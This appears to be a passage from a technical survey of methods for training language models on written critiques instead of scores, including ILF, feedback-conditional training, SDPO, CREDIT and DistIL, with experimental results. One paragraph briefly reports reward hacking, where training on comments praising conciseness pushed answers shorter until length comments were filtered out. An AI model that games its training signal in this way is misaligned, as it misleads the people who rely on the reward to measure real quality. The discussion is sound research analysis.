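The full feedback also contained more facts, including computed chemical properties, docking results and comparisons with known compounds, so its advantage may not come from the words. Much of this information was numerical. In the Stanford post's example, one molecule has no basic amines and one rotatable bond, and the other has one basic amine and nine rotatable bonds, which a table could convey as well as a sentence. The experiment shows that a model can make good use of more information, but it doesn't show how much of that information has to be in prose.

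Another of the experiments comes closer to factual claims because it used HoVer, a benchmark for verifying claims whose evidence lies in several documents. Using Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues reached 60.00 by rewriting the system's prompts, compared with 35.33 for the default prompts and 38.67 for GRPO with the same number of attempts. A fixed budget of attempts favours methods that learn quickly, so GRPO might catch up with more attempts. HoVer also tests claim checking rather than factual writing.

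More importantly, Feedback Descent improves a prompt or a molecule without changing the parameters of the model that proposed it. Training a generator on critiques requires a way to turn their content into weight updates.

### Learning from revised answers

One way to use a critique is to have a model rewrite the answer based on it, then train the generator on the rewritten answer. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, using only 100 critiques, which they wrote themselves. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to reference summaries 51% of the time, give or take five points. However, the reference summaries were weak because they were written by the Reddit users who wrote the posts.

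A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used 5,000 critiques from hired annotators and stronger reference summaries. They called the method imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF. One round goes as follows:

1. The generator writes a draft.
2. A person writes a critique of it.
3. A language model, the reviser, reads the prompt, the draft and the critique and writes several revisions (five in this study).
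4. A model selects the revision that best incorporates the critique.
5. Supervised fine-tuning makes the generator more likely to produce that revision from the prompt alone.

In ILF, the critique affects training only by changing the target answer. The last step uses neither the draft nor the critique, so ILF needs no new training algorithm.

The derivation starts from an ideal generator that writes each answer $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(y)}$, where $R$ is the quality of the answer and $\beta$ sets how strongly quality counts. Moving the real generator towards this ideal amounts to supervised fine-tuning on answers drawn from it. Nobody can draw from it directly, so ILF draws from a substitute distribution $q$, the whole process of drafting, criticising and revising, and weights the $N$ revisions to correct for the substitution:

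$$L(\theta)\approx-\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad w_i\propto\frac{e^{\beta R(y_i)}}{q(y_i)}$$

Dividing by $q$ keeps a revision from getting more weight just because the reviser is likely to write it. But computing $q$ would require summing over every possible draft and critique, so Scheurer and colleagues assume that $q$ is the same for all the sampled revisions. They interpret this as assuming that the revisions are all equally good because the human critiques are high-quality. They then let $\beta$ go to infinity, which gives all the weight to the revision with the highest $R$.

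The assumption seems inconsistent with picking the best revision, but it matters less than it might appear. When $\beta$ is infinite, the revision with the highest $R$ is chosen whatever the values of $q$, unless there is a tie. The risky step is estimating $R$. Scheurer and colleagues ask a model whether the revision incorporates the critique, and use its probability of answering "yes" to measure quality. If a critic misreads the obituary and says the year should be 1979, the revision that follows the critique most closely gets the best score, and the generator learns the wrong year.

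### The summarisation study

For each Reddit post, the 31 annotators compared two summaries, wrote a critique of a third, and wrote their own ideal summary in at most 48 tokens. Data collection and human evaluation together cost about $40,000. Each critique addressed the summary's most important shortcoming, which was missing information in 77% of cases and inaccuracy in only 16%. Evaluators later ranked summaries by overall quality, so the study did not measure factual precision separately.

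The results below are the share of comparisons in which evaluators preferred a method's summary to the annotator's ideal summary. Scheurer and colleagues ran two evaluations, and the absolute figures differ because human rankings are noisy.

| Method | First evaluation (%) | Second evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the drafts | 22.5 | – |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on drafts | 27.3 | – |
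| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9 | 35.4 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Best of 64 drafts, chosen by a reward model | above 31.3 | 45.1 |
| ILF, then best of 64 | – | 50.8 |

The reward model learned from the annotators' comparisons, so it represents scalar feedback. On its own, it scored nine points higher than ILF alone, although it needs 64 summaries for each one a user sees. The hybrid reached 50.8%, level with the human summaries. This suggests that critiques and comparisons provided partly different information. However, there is no result for combining the reward model with a generator fine-tuned on drafts, which would show how much of the hybrid's gain came from the critiques.

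ILF led fine-tuning on human summaries by 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, with standard errors of about 1.7 points on each figure. Even a tie is interesting, because evaluators thought the human summaries were much better than the revisions. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the revisions were easier to imitate because they were closer to what GPT-3 would write on its own. A person writing a critique can supply the missing content and leave the wording to a model.

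Evaluators preferred revisions written without a critique to the original drafts 59.4% of the time. Adding the critique raised this to 63.9%, and selecting among five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Roughly half of the final improvement over an even split therefore came from asking the model to try again. The critiques had a clearer effect on the main fault they named. Revisions fixed it 30.8% of the time without the critique, 49.6% with it, and 57.4% after selection.

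The selection step was also weak. The model's choice beat a random revision in 56.0% of comparisons, while taking the longest revision won 65.0%. Length is a sensible guide when most complaints are about omissions, but it would be a poor guide to factual precision, since accurate answers tend to be shorter.

Annotators' working times also suggest that written feedback takes substantial extra work. A comparison took 61.5 seconds on average, a critique 182.5 and an ideal summary 195.5. Apparently, either annotators had not already formulated a critique when they judged a summary, or writing it down was slow. Writing a critique was only 13 seconds faster than writing an ideal summary, although the saving should be larger for a long answer that needs only one correction.

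More data helped, and the type of critique probably mattered too. With 100 critiques, the larger study's ILF model did worse than the model that wrote the drafts, contrary to the earlier result. Scheurer and colleagues point out that the critiques they wrote themselves had often stated what the revision should contain, while the hired annotators wrote more freely. Repeating the whole procedure on new drafts gave mixed results. A model trained in three rounds of 100 critiques was no better than one trained in a single round of 300 when training continued from round to round (a 50.9% win rate), but it won 55.6% of comparisons when training started afresh on all three sets.

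### Which models can use a critique

ILF depends on a reviser that can fix the problems identified in a critique without changing anything else. To test this ability, Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove up to three specified insults from sentences that contained as many as ten. An output counted as correct only if it exactly matched the target sentence.

| GPT-3 model | Exact matches (%) |
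|---|---|
| Ada (the smallest) | 1.2 |
| Babbage (about 1 billion parameters) | 1.7 |
| Curie (6.7 billion) | 8.2 |
| Davinci (175 billion) | 38.5 |

The task requires following an unusual instruction while copying everything else accurately, but it needs no knowledge. Only the largest models of that generation learned to do this, and even they were unreliable. Versions that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions did no better, with the largest scoring 35.8%. The study therefore used only 175-billion-parameter models afterwards.

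Much smaller models can now use feedback to correct answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), Gemini-3-Flash planted an error in good answers to difficult questions, for example by swapping a name or number, reversing cause and effect, deleting an essential detail, or flipping a logical condition. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% of the errors with feedback and 42.7% without it. Gemini-3-Flash fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it.

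Qwen3-8B is about the size of the GPT-3 model that scored 8.2% on the insults. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but small size is clearly less of a barrier than it was. Most of the questions concerned software, mathematics and logic, so the result only partly applies to biographies. A strong model can often spot a wrong library name in code by rereading it, but it can't learn that an obscure botanist died in 1978 by rereading a biography. Critiques with outside evidence could therefore matter more for factual text than Gemini's nine-point gain suggests.

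*Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models including Claude 3.7 and Llama-4-Maverick did not fully incorporate external feedback. The model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning did not explain this failure, and changing the sampling strategy helped only modestly.

A successful revision is useful for training only if the selection step picks it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where the revision written with feedback fixed the error and the one written without it did not. A strong judge that compared the two without seeing the feedback preferred the correct one only 54.6% of the time when Gemini wrote the revisions, and 80.9% when Qwen did. A judge that read the feedback and checked whether the revision had addressed it agreed well with human annotators on planted errors. This supports ILF's practice of asking whether a revision addresses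 the critique instead of which answer is better, provided the critique is right.

### Learning from comments

ILF discards the critique once the answer has been revised. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, instead keep the critique as text that the generator reads during training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), orders training methods by how much they compress feedback, from those that condition on whole critiques to those that use preference pairs.

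Luo and colleagues object to scores for three reasons. First, "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8. Second, a remark such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" has no natural numerical value. Third, when training mixes tasks, praise for an easy sum and praise for a difficult program are put on the same scale, although the model earns praise far more often for the sum.

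Their alternative is a feedback-conditional policy, a generator that learns to produce the kind of answer that would receive a given comment. The original model writes an answer $y$, an evaluator writes a comment $c$ on it, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x),\;c\sim p(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\big]$$

This method is supervised fine-tuning with the comment placed before the prompt. Both good and bad answers serve as targets, each paired with the comment it received. The flawed Halvik biography, for example, might follow the comment "Fluent, but two details are wrong." When someone uses the finished generator, the software puts a favourable comment, such as "Accurate in every detail", before the question, and the generator writes an answer to match.

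A perfectly trained policy would satisfy

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(c\mid x,y)$$

so it reweights the original model's answers by how likely each would be to receive the comment. Suppose the original model gives Halvik's death as 1987 in 70% of biographies, gives 1978 in 10%, and leaves the year out in 20%. If the evaluator calls the 1978 and yearless versions accurate and never the 1987 version, then under the comment "accurate" the policy gives 1978 a third of the time and omits the year two-thirds of the time. False dates disappear, mostly through silence. If the original model never writes 1978, the reweighting cannot produce it.

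This limitation matters for factual text. The strongest argument for critiques was that they can contain the correct year, but here the targets are always answers that the model wrote itself. With a comment such as "1978, not 1987" in the context, training would still make the answer "1987" more likely. ILF instead includes the correction in the target.

Luo and colleagues then add an online stage. The generator produces an answer conditioned on a favourable comment, the evaluator writes a new comment on that answer, and training pairs the answer with the new comment. If the generator writes 1987 despite the request for accuracy, the next update associates that answer with criticism instead of praise.

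They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with mathematics and general reasoning tasks and no long factual answers. GPT-5-nano wrote the comments and also gave the numerical scores used to train the GRPO baseline. Average accuracies were:

| Training | Learns from | Mathematics (%) | General reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | Correct/incorrect labels | 30.4 | 44.6 |
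| Feedback-conditional, first stage | Comments | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | Scores | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | Labels and scores | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Feedback-conditional, both stages | Comments | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The full method roughly ties with the best score-based training. The 0.3-point leads mean little, since changing the number of prompts per round moved the new method's mathematics average from 35.3% to 38.7%. The generator did learn to use the comments, and learning to write bad answers on request did not stop it from writing good ones. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, its accuracy after the first stage was 68.5% when given a favourable comment and 17.1% when given a scathing one, compared with 63.8% for the untrained model.

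GPT-5-nano scored the finished generator lower than it scored the GRPO model, although the two were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method avoids reward hacking. But a related problem arose when the favourable comments praised conciseness. Answers got shorter each round and training became unstable, so the team filtered out comments about length. Evidently, training on comments can push a model towards short answers, as training on factuality scores can.

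The tie with GRPO is little evidence about the value of detailed critiques, because the comments had almost no detail. The prompt gave GPT-5-nano the reference answer for judging correctness, but told it to describe the answer being judged only with adjectives and adverbs and not to mention where that answer went wrong or could improve. A typical comment was "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose". The method also used some numbers. The first stage used one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, and the team used scores to decide which comments counted as favourable. The experiment does show that a generator can learn from vague remarks without maximising a reward.

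### Failed attempts and the reviser

Imitation seems to have a disadvantage compared with reinforcement learning. ILF needs a faulty draft to obtain a critique but then discards it, so training lowers the probability of the error "1987" only indirectly, whereas GRPO can penalise it directly. A generator trained only on good revisions might keep its old errors as less likely alternatives.

Critiques have the advantage when every attempt gets the same failing score. GRPO then produces no training signal, while a critique can still turn one of the failures into a usable target. *MulFeRL* (2026) addresses this situation by adding verbal feedback to reinforcement learning, so that failed samples also provide a training signal.

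Feedback-conditional training handles failures differently, by using them as examples. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) relates it to goal relabelling, a reinforcement learning technique that treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful example of another. For instance, a robot that pushes a block to the wrong spot has still shown how to reach that spot. Similarly, a biography with two false details is a good example of one that would receive the comment "two details are wrong". But Luo and colleagues discarded problems on which all eight initial answers were incorrect, so their first stage did not use those failures, and a score-based method would also have learned nothing from them.

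A more serious weakness of ILF is its dependence on the reviser. If the reviser is stronger than the generator, some of the gain may come from copying a better model, whatever the critique contains. The summarisation study provides a control for this, because the same model wrote the drafts and the revisions. GPT-3 won 27.3% of comparisons after fine-tuning on the drafts and 31.3% after fine-tuning on the revisions, so the critiques, rewriting and selection together account for four percentage points.

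A generator may lack the knowledge to revise its own work. Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction gets worse when the source of the critique shares the generator's blind spots, and that internal feedback can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. Search results can supply the missing fact. A reviser given the obituary's date only has to make a small edit, which an 8-billion-parameter model can now do. The quality of the revision then depends mostly on the critic, and a mistaken critic does more damage to ILF than an equally mistaken scorer might do to GRPO. Random errors in scores partly cancel out over many samples, whereas a wrong critique can put a whole false sentence into the training data.

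Even a correct revision may teach a generator little that carries over to other biographies. Changing 1987 to 1978 corrects one fact about one botanist, and the next biography will be about someone else. The generator should learn a more general habit, such as leaving out an award it is unsure about, but scores can teach that too. The summarisation study avoids this difficulty because everything a good summary needs is in the Reddit post, so a generator that learns to pick out the important details can do the same with any new post. A generator that writes biographies from memory has no such source, and ILF's results don't show how far its corrections would generalise to people outside the training set.

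## Critiques inside reinforcement learning

A critic may review the Halvik biography during training, but none will review the draft when a user later asks about another botanist, so the generator has to write a better first answer. To achieve this, ILF fine-tunes the generator on good revisions and gives no weight to failed ones. In 2026 several groups instead used critiques inside reinforcement learning, where the generator keeps writing new answers, gets feedback on them and can learn from the bad ones too. They tested their methods on puzzles, mathematics, code, science questions and some creative writing. None of these tests measured the factual precision of long answers, so any conclusion about biographies is an extrapolation from other tasks.

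### Training the first attempt on the revision

Song and colleagues treat each training example as a short conversation. The generator answers a prompt $x_0$ with a first attempt $y_0$, and a critic writes a critique of it. The prompt, attempt and critique together form a longer prompt $x_1$, which the generator answers with a revision $y_1$. Both $y_0$ and $y_1$ get a score $R$ between 0 and 1.

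Running GRPO on the whole conversation to maximise the sum of the two scores mostly teaches the generator to revise well. Because a critique always follows, training gives it little incentive to get the first attempt right. On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 37.3% at the first attempt after ordinary GRPO and 35.2% after the conversational version.

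The first of the two methods that Song and colleagues propose is a form of self-distillation. It takes the revision, which the generator wrote with the critique in view, and adjusts the probability of writing it from the prompt alone. The parameters move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1^i\mid x_0),\qquad A_i=R(y_1^i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(y_0^j)$$

The baseline this formula subtracts is the average score of the first attempts. GRPO would normally subtract the average score of the revisions, which fails when the critic is good. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and the critiques then lead to eight correct revisions. If the baseline were the revisions' own average, every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the generator would learn nothing from them. With the first attempts' average of 0.25 as the baseline, every advantage is 0.75, and it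 shrinks only as the first attempts improve.

This would happen often. If each revision succeeds with probability $p$, all $N$ of them get the same score with probability $p^N+(1-p)^N$. With $p=0.95$ and $N=8$, this would happen in 66% of groups.

A failed revision gets a negative advantage if some of the first attempts succeeded, so training pushes the generator away from it. Fine-tuning only on successful revisions, as ILF does, is a special case of the same formula with no baseline, and it did worse in the experiments.

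Song and colleagues train on revisions that the generator writes after reading the critique. A strict derivation would multiply each revision by $\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_0)/\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x_1)$, its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. They dropped this ratio, which varies widely over long answers, and found training more stable and more successful without it. The ratio would also have given almost no weight to any revision containing a fact that the generator would never have written unaided. Dropping it biases the estimate but gives full weight to a correction such as "1978".

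### Predicting the critique

The second method, feedback modelling, keeps the conversational version of GRPO and adds a task. Given a prompt and an attempt, the generator must predict the critic's words. Training maximises the conversation's reward minus a multiple of

$$L_{\text{critique}}=-\sum_k\log\pi_\theta(c_k\mid x,y,c_{<k})$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th token of the critique. The loss treats the attempt $y$ as fixed, so the generator can't lower it by writing answers whose critiques are easy to guess.

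The generator never practises writing a corrected answer, so it isn't obvious why this should improve its first attempt. Song and colleagues argue that scores carry little signal while successes are rare, and that predicting critiques develops parts of the model's internal representation that scores barely affect. Their proof uses a simplified model and a fixed batch of answers. The idea is fairly intuitive in the Halvik case. A generator that can predict "she died in 1978, not 1987" must have stored the correct year somewhere, but it has learned to state that year in a critique and might still write 1987 in a biography.

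The results below are for first attempts, with no critique available. The mathematics rows come from training on DAPO, a collection of problems, and the writing scores run from 1 to 10.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO on the conversation | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
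| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| AIME24 | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Critiques helped most on the puzzles, where the test problems closely resemble the training problems. On MATH500, the lead over GRPO was only two to four points. Biographies of new people seem closer to MATH500, since each one needs different facts. Binary Matrix is an exception because the conversational version of GRPO achieved nearly all of the gain there without either new method.

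The critic was Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times the size of the learner. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowledge in the larger model's critiques, which GRPO could not use. Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or its opposite. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so a second try after being told only whether the first answer was correct doesn't explain the gains.

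The bare verdict covers the whole answer, though, while a critique can point to the faulty step. A control that gave only the location of the error, such as "step 3 is incorrect", would have shown how much the explanation adds.

A generator trained with feedback modelling can also criticise its own drafts when no critic is present. Song and colleagues let it do so for up to five rounds, and the improvement levelled off after a few.

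### Rereading the answer with the feedback in view

Both of those methods need the generator to write a second answer. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, gets by with the first. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), and one round goes as follows:

1. The generator writes an answer from the prompt alone.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message from a program.
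3. The same model rereads its answer with the feedback in its prompt. At each position it works out how likely each possible next token now seems.
4. Training moves the generator's original probabilities towards these better-informed ones.

In the third step the model acts as its own teacher. The change in a token's probability becomes that token's credit. With $f_i$ for the feedback on answer $i$ and $v$ for any possible next token, the two advantages are

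$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j,\qquad A_{i,t}^{\text{SDPO}}(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f_i,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same credit, while SDPO assigns credit separately at each position, both to the token the generator chose and to tokens it didn't choose.

Suppose each year is one token and, after "She died in", the generator gives 1987 a probability of 70% and 1978 a probability of 10%. Given the critique, it gives them 2% and 95%. The advantage of 1987 is then log(0.02/0.70) = −3.6 and that of 1978 is log(0.95/0.10) = +2.3. If the critique doesn't mention the sentence about Uppsala, the tokens there should get a credit near zero. The generator can therefore learn from one flawed biography which word was wrong and which word to use instead.

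SDPO should be better at bringing out facts the generator has partly learned than at teaching it new ones, because its basic update weights each token's advantage by the generator's current probability for that token. If the generator gave 1978 a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, the update towards it would be dozens of times weaker, even though the advantage would be larger.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO with Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using runtime errors and failed tests as feedback. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generations. The extra reading adds little time because a model can process an existing answer much faster than it can write a new one. Fine-tuning on successful answers from the self-teacher, which is close to ILF, reached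 42.7% and needed twice as many generations as SDPO.

One of their ablations helps show whether the gain comes from richer information or from assigning credit more finely. They averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token got the same value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO. Giving each token its own credit improved the result further, and also giving credit to the alternative tokens at each position improved it again. Richer information and finer credit both seem to help, at least in code.

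Another ablation varied the content of the feedback. Error messages alone gave 39.9%, a correct program from another of the model's attempts gave 42.6%, and the two together gave 48.3%. Adding the failed program to the teacher's prompt lowered this to 44.5%, because the teacher then tended to stick with the original approach. The headline result therefore depends on showing the teacher both a working solution and a message about what went wrong. Groups of sampled biographies will seldom include one with no errors, and no compiler can list the mistakes in the rest, so a critic with a search engine would have to supply both an error-free biography and a list of mistakes.

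The method also needs a capable model, since a weak one can't identify which tokens the feedback applies to. SDPO's lead over GRPO shrank on smaller Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Blending the two methods' advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

### When every sampled answer fails

Unlike SDPO, which replaces GRPO's advantages, *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scores and uses critiques to find better answers to score. The generator first writes a group of answers, and a reward system scores and critiques each one. If none is correct, the generator revises its answers using the critiques. The method then adds a few of the revisions to the original answers, choosing correct ones first, and continues training on the combined group.

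If a group contains seven wrong answers scored 0 and one correct revision scored 1, the average is 1/8, so the revision gets an advantage of +7/8 and each wrong answer gets −1/8. Every advantage would be zero without the revision. An extra weighting increases the influence of tokens to which the generator currently assigns low probability, since those are the ones it most needs to learn.

Before building the method, Zhang and colleagues looked at the training questions that Qwen2.5-7B still failed in all four tries after ordinary reinforcement learning, about 29% of the total. When told only that its solution was wrong, the model corrected its answers to 7.1% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer did not help (6.9%), but with a step-by-step critique the model corrected 55.4%.

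The final answer probably didn't help because the task was mathematics, and a number such as 7/25 doesn't show how to derive it. In a biography, the correct year is enough to fix a wrong one, so the result may not apply to factual text.

Critique-GRPO beat GRPO by about 4.5 points on average across eight reasoning tests on Qwen3-8B. When the model wrote its own critiques, it scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, 16.7 points higher than with GRPO. That contest has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to five problems.

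### Where token credit goes astray

SDPO assumes that a change in a token's probability shows whether the token was a mistake, but the teacher may prefer other words for reasons unrelated to correctness. Kara and Ersoy (2026) show in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* how much the reliability of this signal depends on the form of the feedback. They trained the small Qwen3-1.7B model on mathematics in three ways: with pass/fail scores, by self-distillation from a reference solution, and by self-distillation from a critique that followed the model's own steps.

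Average accuracy was 19.72% with scores, 30.56% with the reference solution and 35.83% with the critique. The five-point gap between the critique and the reference solution is uncertain because the test had only 30 problems, with 12 samples each, and Kara and Ersoy reported each method's best checkpoint on that same test. They also chose hard training problems, on which they expected self-distillation to do better than GRPO.

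Their token-level plots show that a teacher given the reference solution lowered the probability of nearly every token, even in a correct answer, because the reference used a different method and different wording. The step-by-step critique produced negative credit mainly at the error, but only when the critic copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the faulty one. If the critic only marked a step as correct, the teacher favoured other phrasings and again penalised good text.

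For Halvik, the natural critique "the first three sentences are fine, but she died in 1978" may therefore be worse training material than the same biography with one year changed, though a critique in that form is close to a revision.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, describe a related fault. They prove, under an idealised assumption about the model's probabilities, that the credits for an answer add up to a measure of how much the answer helps predict the feedback. An answer can score well by solving the problem or by using phrases that correlate with good feedback on any problem. In one programming example, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" earned about as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

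Their remedy, called CREDIT, checks whether a token would look just as good under a different question. The model reads the same answer and feedback again, but with another prompt $x'$ from the training batch in place of the real one, and the algorithm subtracts part of the result:

$$R_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}-\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x',f,y_{<t})$$

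Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the generator, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Shen and colleagues compared the methods on four sciences and a tool-use test, and separately on LiveCodeBench:

| Test and model | GRPO | SDPO | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and tools, Qwen3-8B (%) | 58.4 | 66.0 | 67.0 |
| Science and tools, OLMo-3-7B (%) | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B (%) | – | 48.1 | 49.8 |

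The correction adds about 1% to training time. Its effect is clearest on OLMo, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.1% on biology and from 61.5% to 67.4% on tool use. The other gains are small relative to the uncertainty, which was at least ±5 points on each subject. Stronger corrections, with $\lambda$ above 0.1, lowered accuracy.

For biographies, including the correction in the feedback might be counterproductive. If the feedback contains "Halvik died in 1978", the teacher may assign high probability to 1978 after "She died in" even when the prompt names someone else. CREDIT would then treat the corrected fact as generic and reduce its credit. The reduction is mild at $\lambda=0.1$, and the feedback in the science tests also contained the correct answer without obvious harm, but nobody has tested this on biographies.

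### A better teacher and a worse student

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. Even if the feedback makes the teacher better than the student on average, SDPO's way of moving the student towards the teacher can make the student worse.

They prove this with a choice between three actions, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The numbers here are an illustration of the same effect:

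| Action | Reward | Student (%) | Teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 60 | 1 |
| Bad | 0 | 35 | 49 |

The student's average reward is 0.35 and the teacher's is 0.505. The teacher almost never picks the mediocre action, so the update sharply reduces the student's probability for it. SDPO's logarithmic credits redistribute that probability among the other actions in proportion to the student's existing probabilities, adjusted for the teacher's preferences. In an idealised small step, the average reward falls because about four-fifths of the redistributed probability goes to the bad action, which the student already chose far more often than the excellent one.

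In factual writing, the mediocre action might be a biography that leaves out the year of death. A teacher given the obituary would not cause this problem, because it would nearly always produce the right year. A teacher given only the critique "be more specific" might cause it, because it would stop omitting the year without having been given the correct one.

Another problem is that SDPO assigns credit to each token separately, without accounting for how an early choice affects what follows. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step task in which student and teacher disagree only after one of the possible first choices. Token-by-token credit never changes the first choice, so the average reward stops rising at 1/3. Credit that accounts for later disagreement raises it to 2/5.

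The invented medal could cause the same problem. Suppose the teacher marks only "Orrin" as wrong, and not the words "She won the" before it. Local credit makes "Orrin" less likely, but the generator still writes "She won the" and then has to name some other medal. To remove the sentence, training has to penalise the words that come before "Orrin".

Agrawal and colleagues propose DistIL, which changes both parts of the update. It passes disagreement at later tokens back to earlier ones, and it weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. In the three-action example, a small step then moves the student straight towards the teacher, and about three-quarters of the probability removed from the mediocre action goes to the excellent one. The new weighting also addresses SDPO's difficulty with unfamiliar facts. If the teacher gives 1978 a probability of 95%, DistIL pushes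 the generator towards it about equally hard whether the generator initially gave it 10% or 0.1%.

The measured gains over SDPO were modest. On four sciences after five hours of training, the averages were:

| Model | GRPO (%) | SDPO (%) | DistIL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.1 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Olmo3-7B | 62.7 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

On LiveCodeBench, DistIL solved 48.2% of problems, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. Agrawal and colleagues also trained two models on 738 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in all 512 attempts, using reference solutions as feedback. GRPO did not change the models' scores. DistIL did best on most of the tests, leading the next method on AIME 2025 by 3.8 points with the smaller model and by 1.4 with the larger.

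### Borrowed confidence

Hübotter and colleagues noticed that SDPO leads to much shorter answers than GRPO and count this as an advantage. In one chemistry example, GRPO's answer contained "Wait" 25 times and was wrong, while SDPO's was correct and a seventh as long.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that the same habit can do harm. They gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems, with and without the full solution in its prompt, and counted words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". Responses averaged 182.5 of these words without the solution and 8.8 with it. A teacher model given the solution has little need to express uncertainty, and the student learns to imitate its confident style without seeing the solution.

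Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Training on the hesitant responses lowered its AIME 2024 score only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, but training on the confident ones lowered it to 20.2%. SDPO with full solutions as feedback lowered the model's original score on the same contest by about 40%, whereas GRPO raised it slightly. Feedback that left out the solution's reasoning lowered the score less.

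This is worrying for factual text, because a model that writes biographies has to detect when it is unsure of a date. A critique that states the year makes the teacher certain of it, but the generator won't have such a critique when it writes about the next botanist. The generator may learn that 1978 is right for Halvik and also that biographies state dates without hedging. It would then make up more dates for obscure people. This remains a guess, because the experiments by Kim and colleagues measured reasoning on mathematics problems. Even so, an evaluation of factual self-distillation should count false claims about people who were not in the training set.

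Generators that look up their facts face a similar risk. *SD-Search* (2026), a method for models that search while they reason, therefore limits what its teacher can see. The paper explains that a teacher shown the retrieved documents and later reasoning may find the answer there and treat searching as unnecessary. The student then learns to search less often instead of searching better.

Self-distillation can also fail to help. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports an audit on five sets of contest mathematics. In one configuration with extended reasoning off, the average score fell from 16.1 to between 13.9 and 15.4, depending on how long the model was trained. With extended reasoning on at test time, the score stayed within about 0.3 points of the original 60.4.

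### Training a hallucination detector

Chen and colleagues used scores when they applied reinforcement learning to long factual answers. The closest test of critiques is *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find false statements in other models' answers. The model was trained on RAGTruth, a collection of generated answers and summaries in which people have marked the passages that the source documents contradict or do not support.

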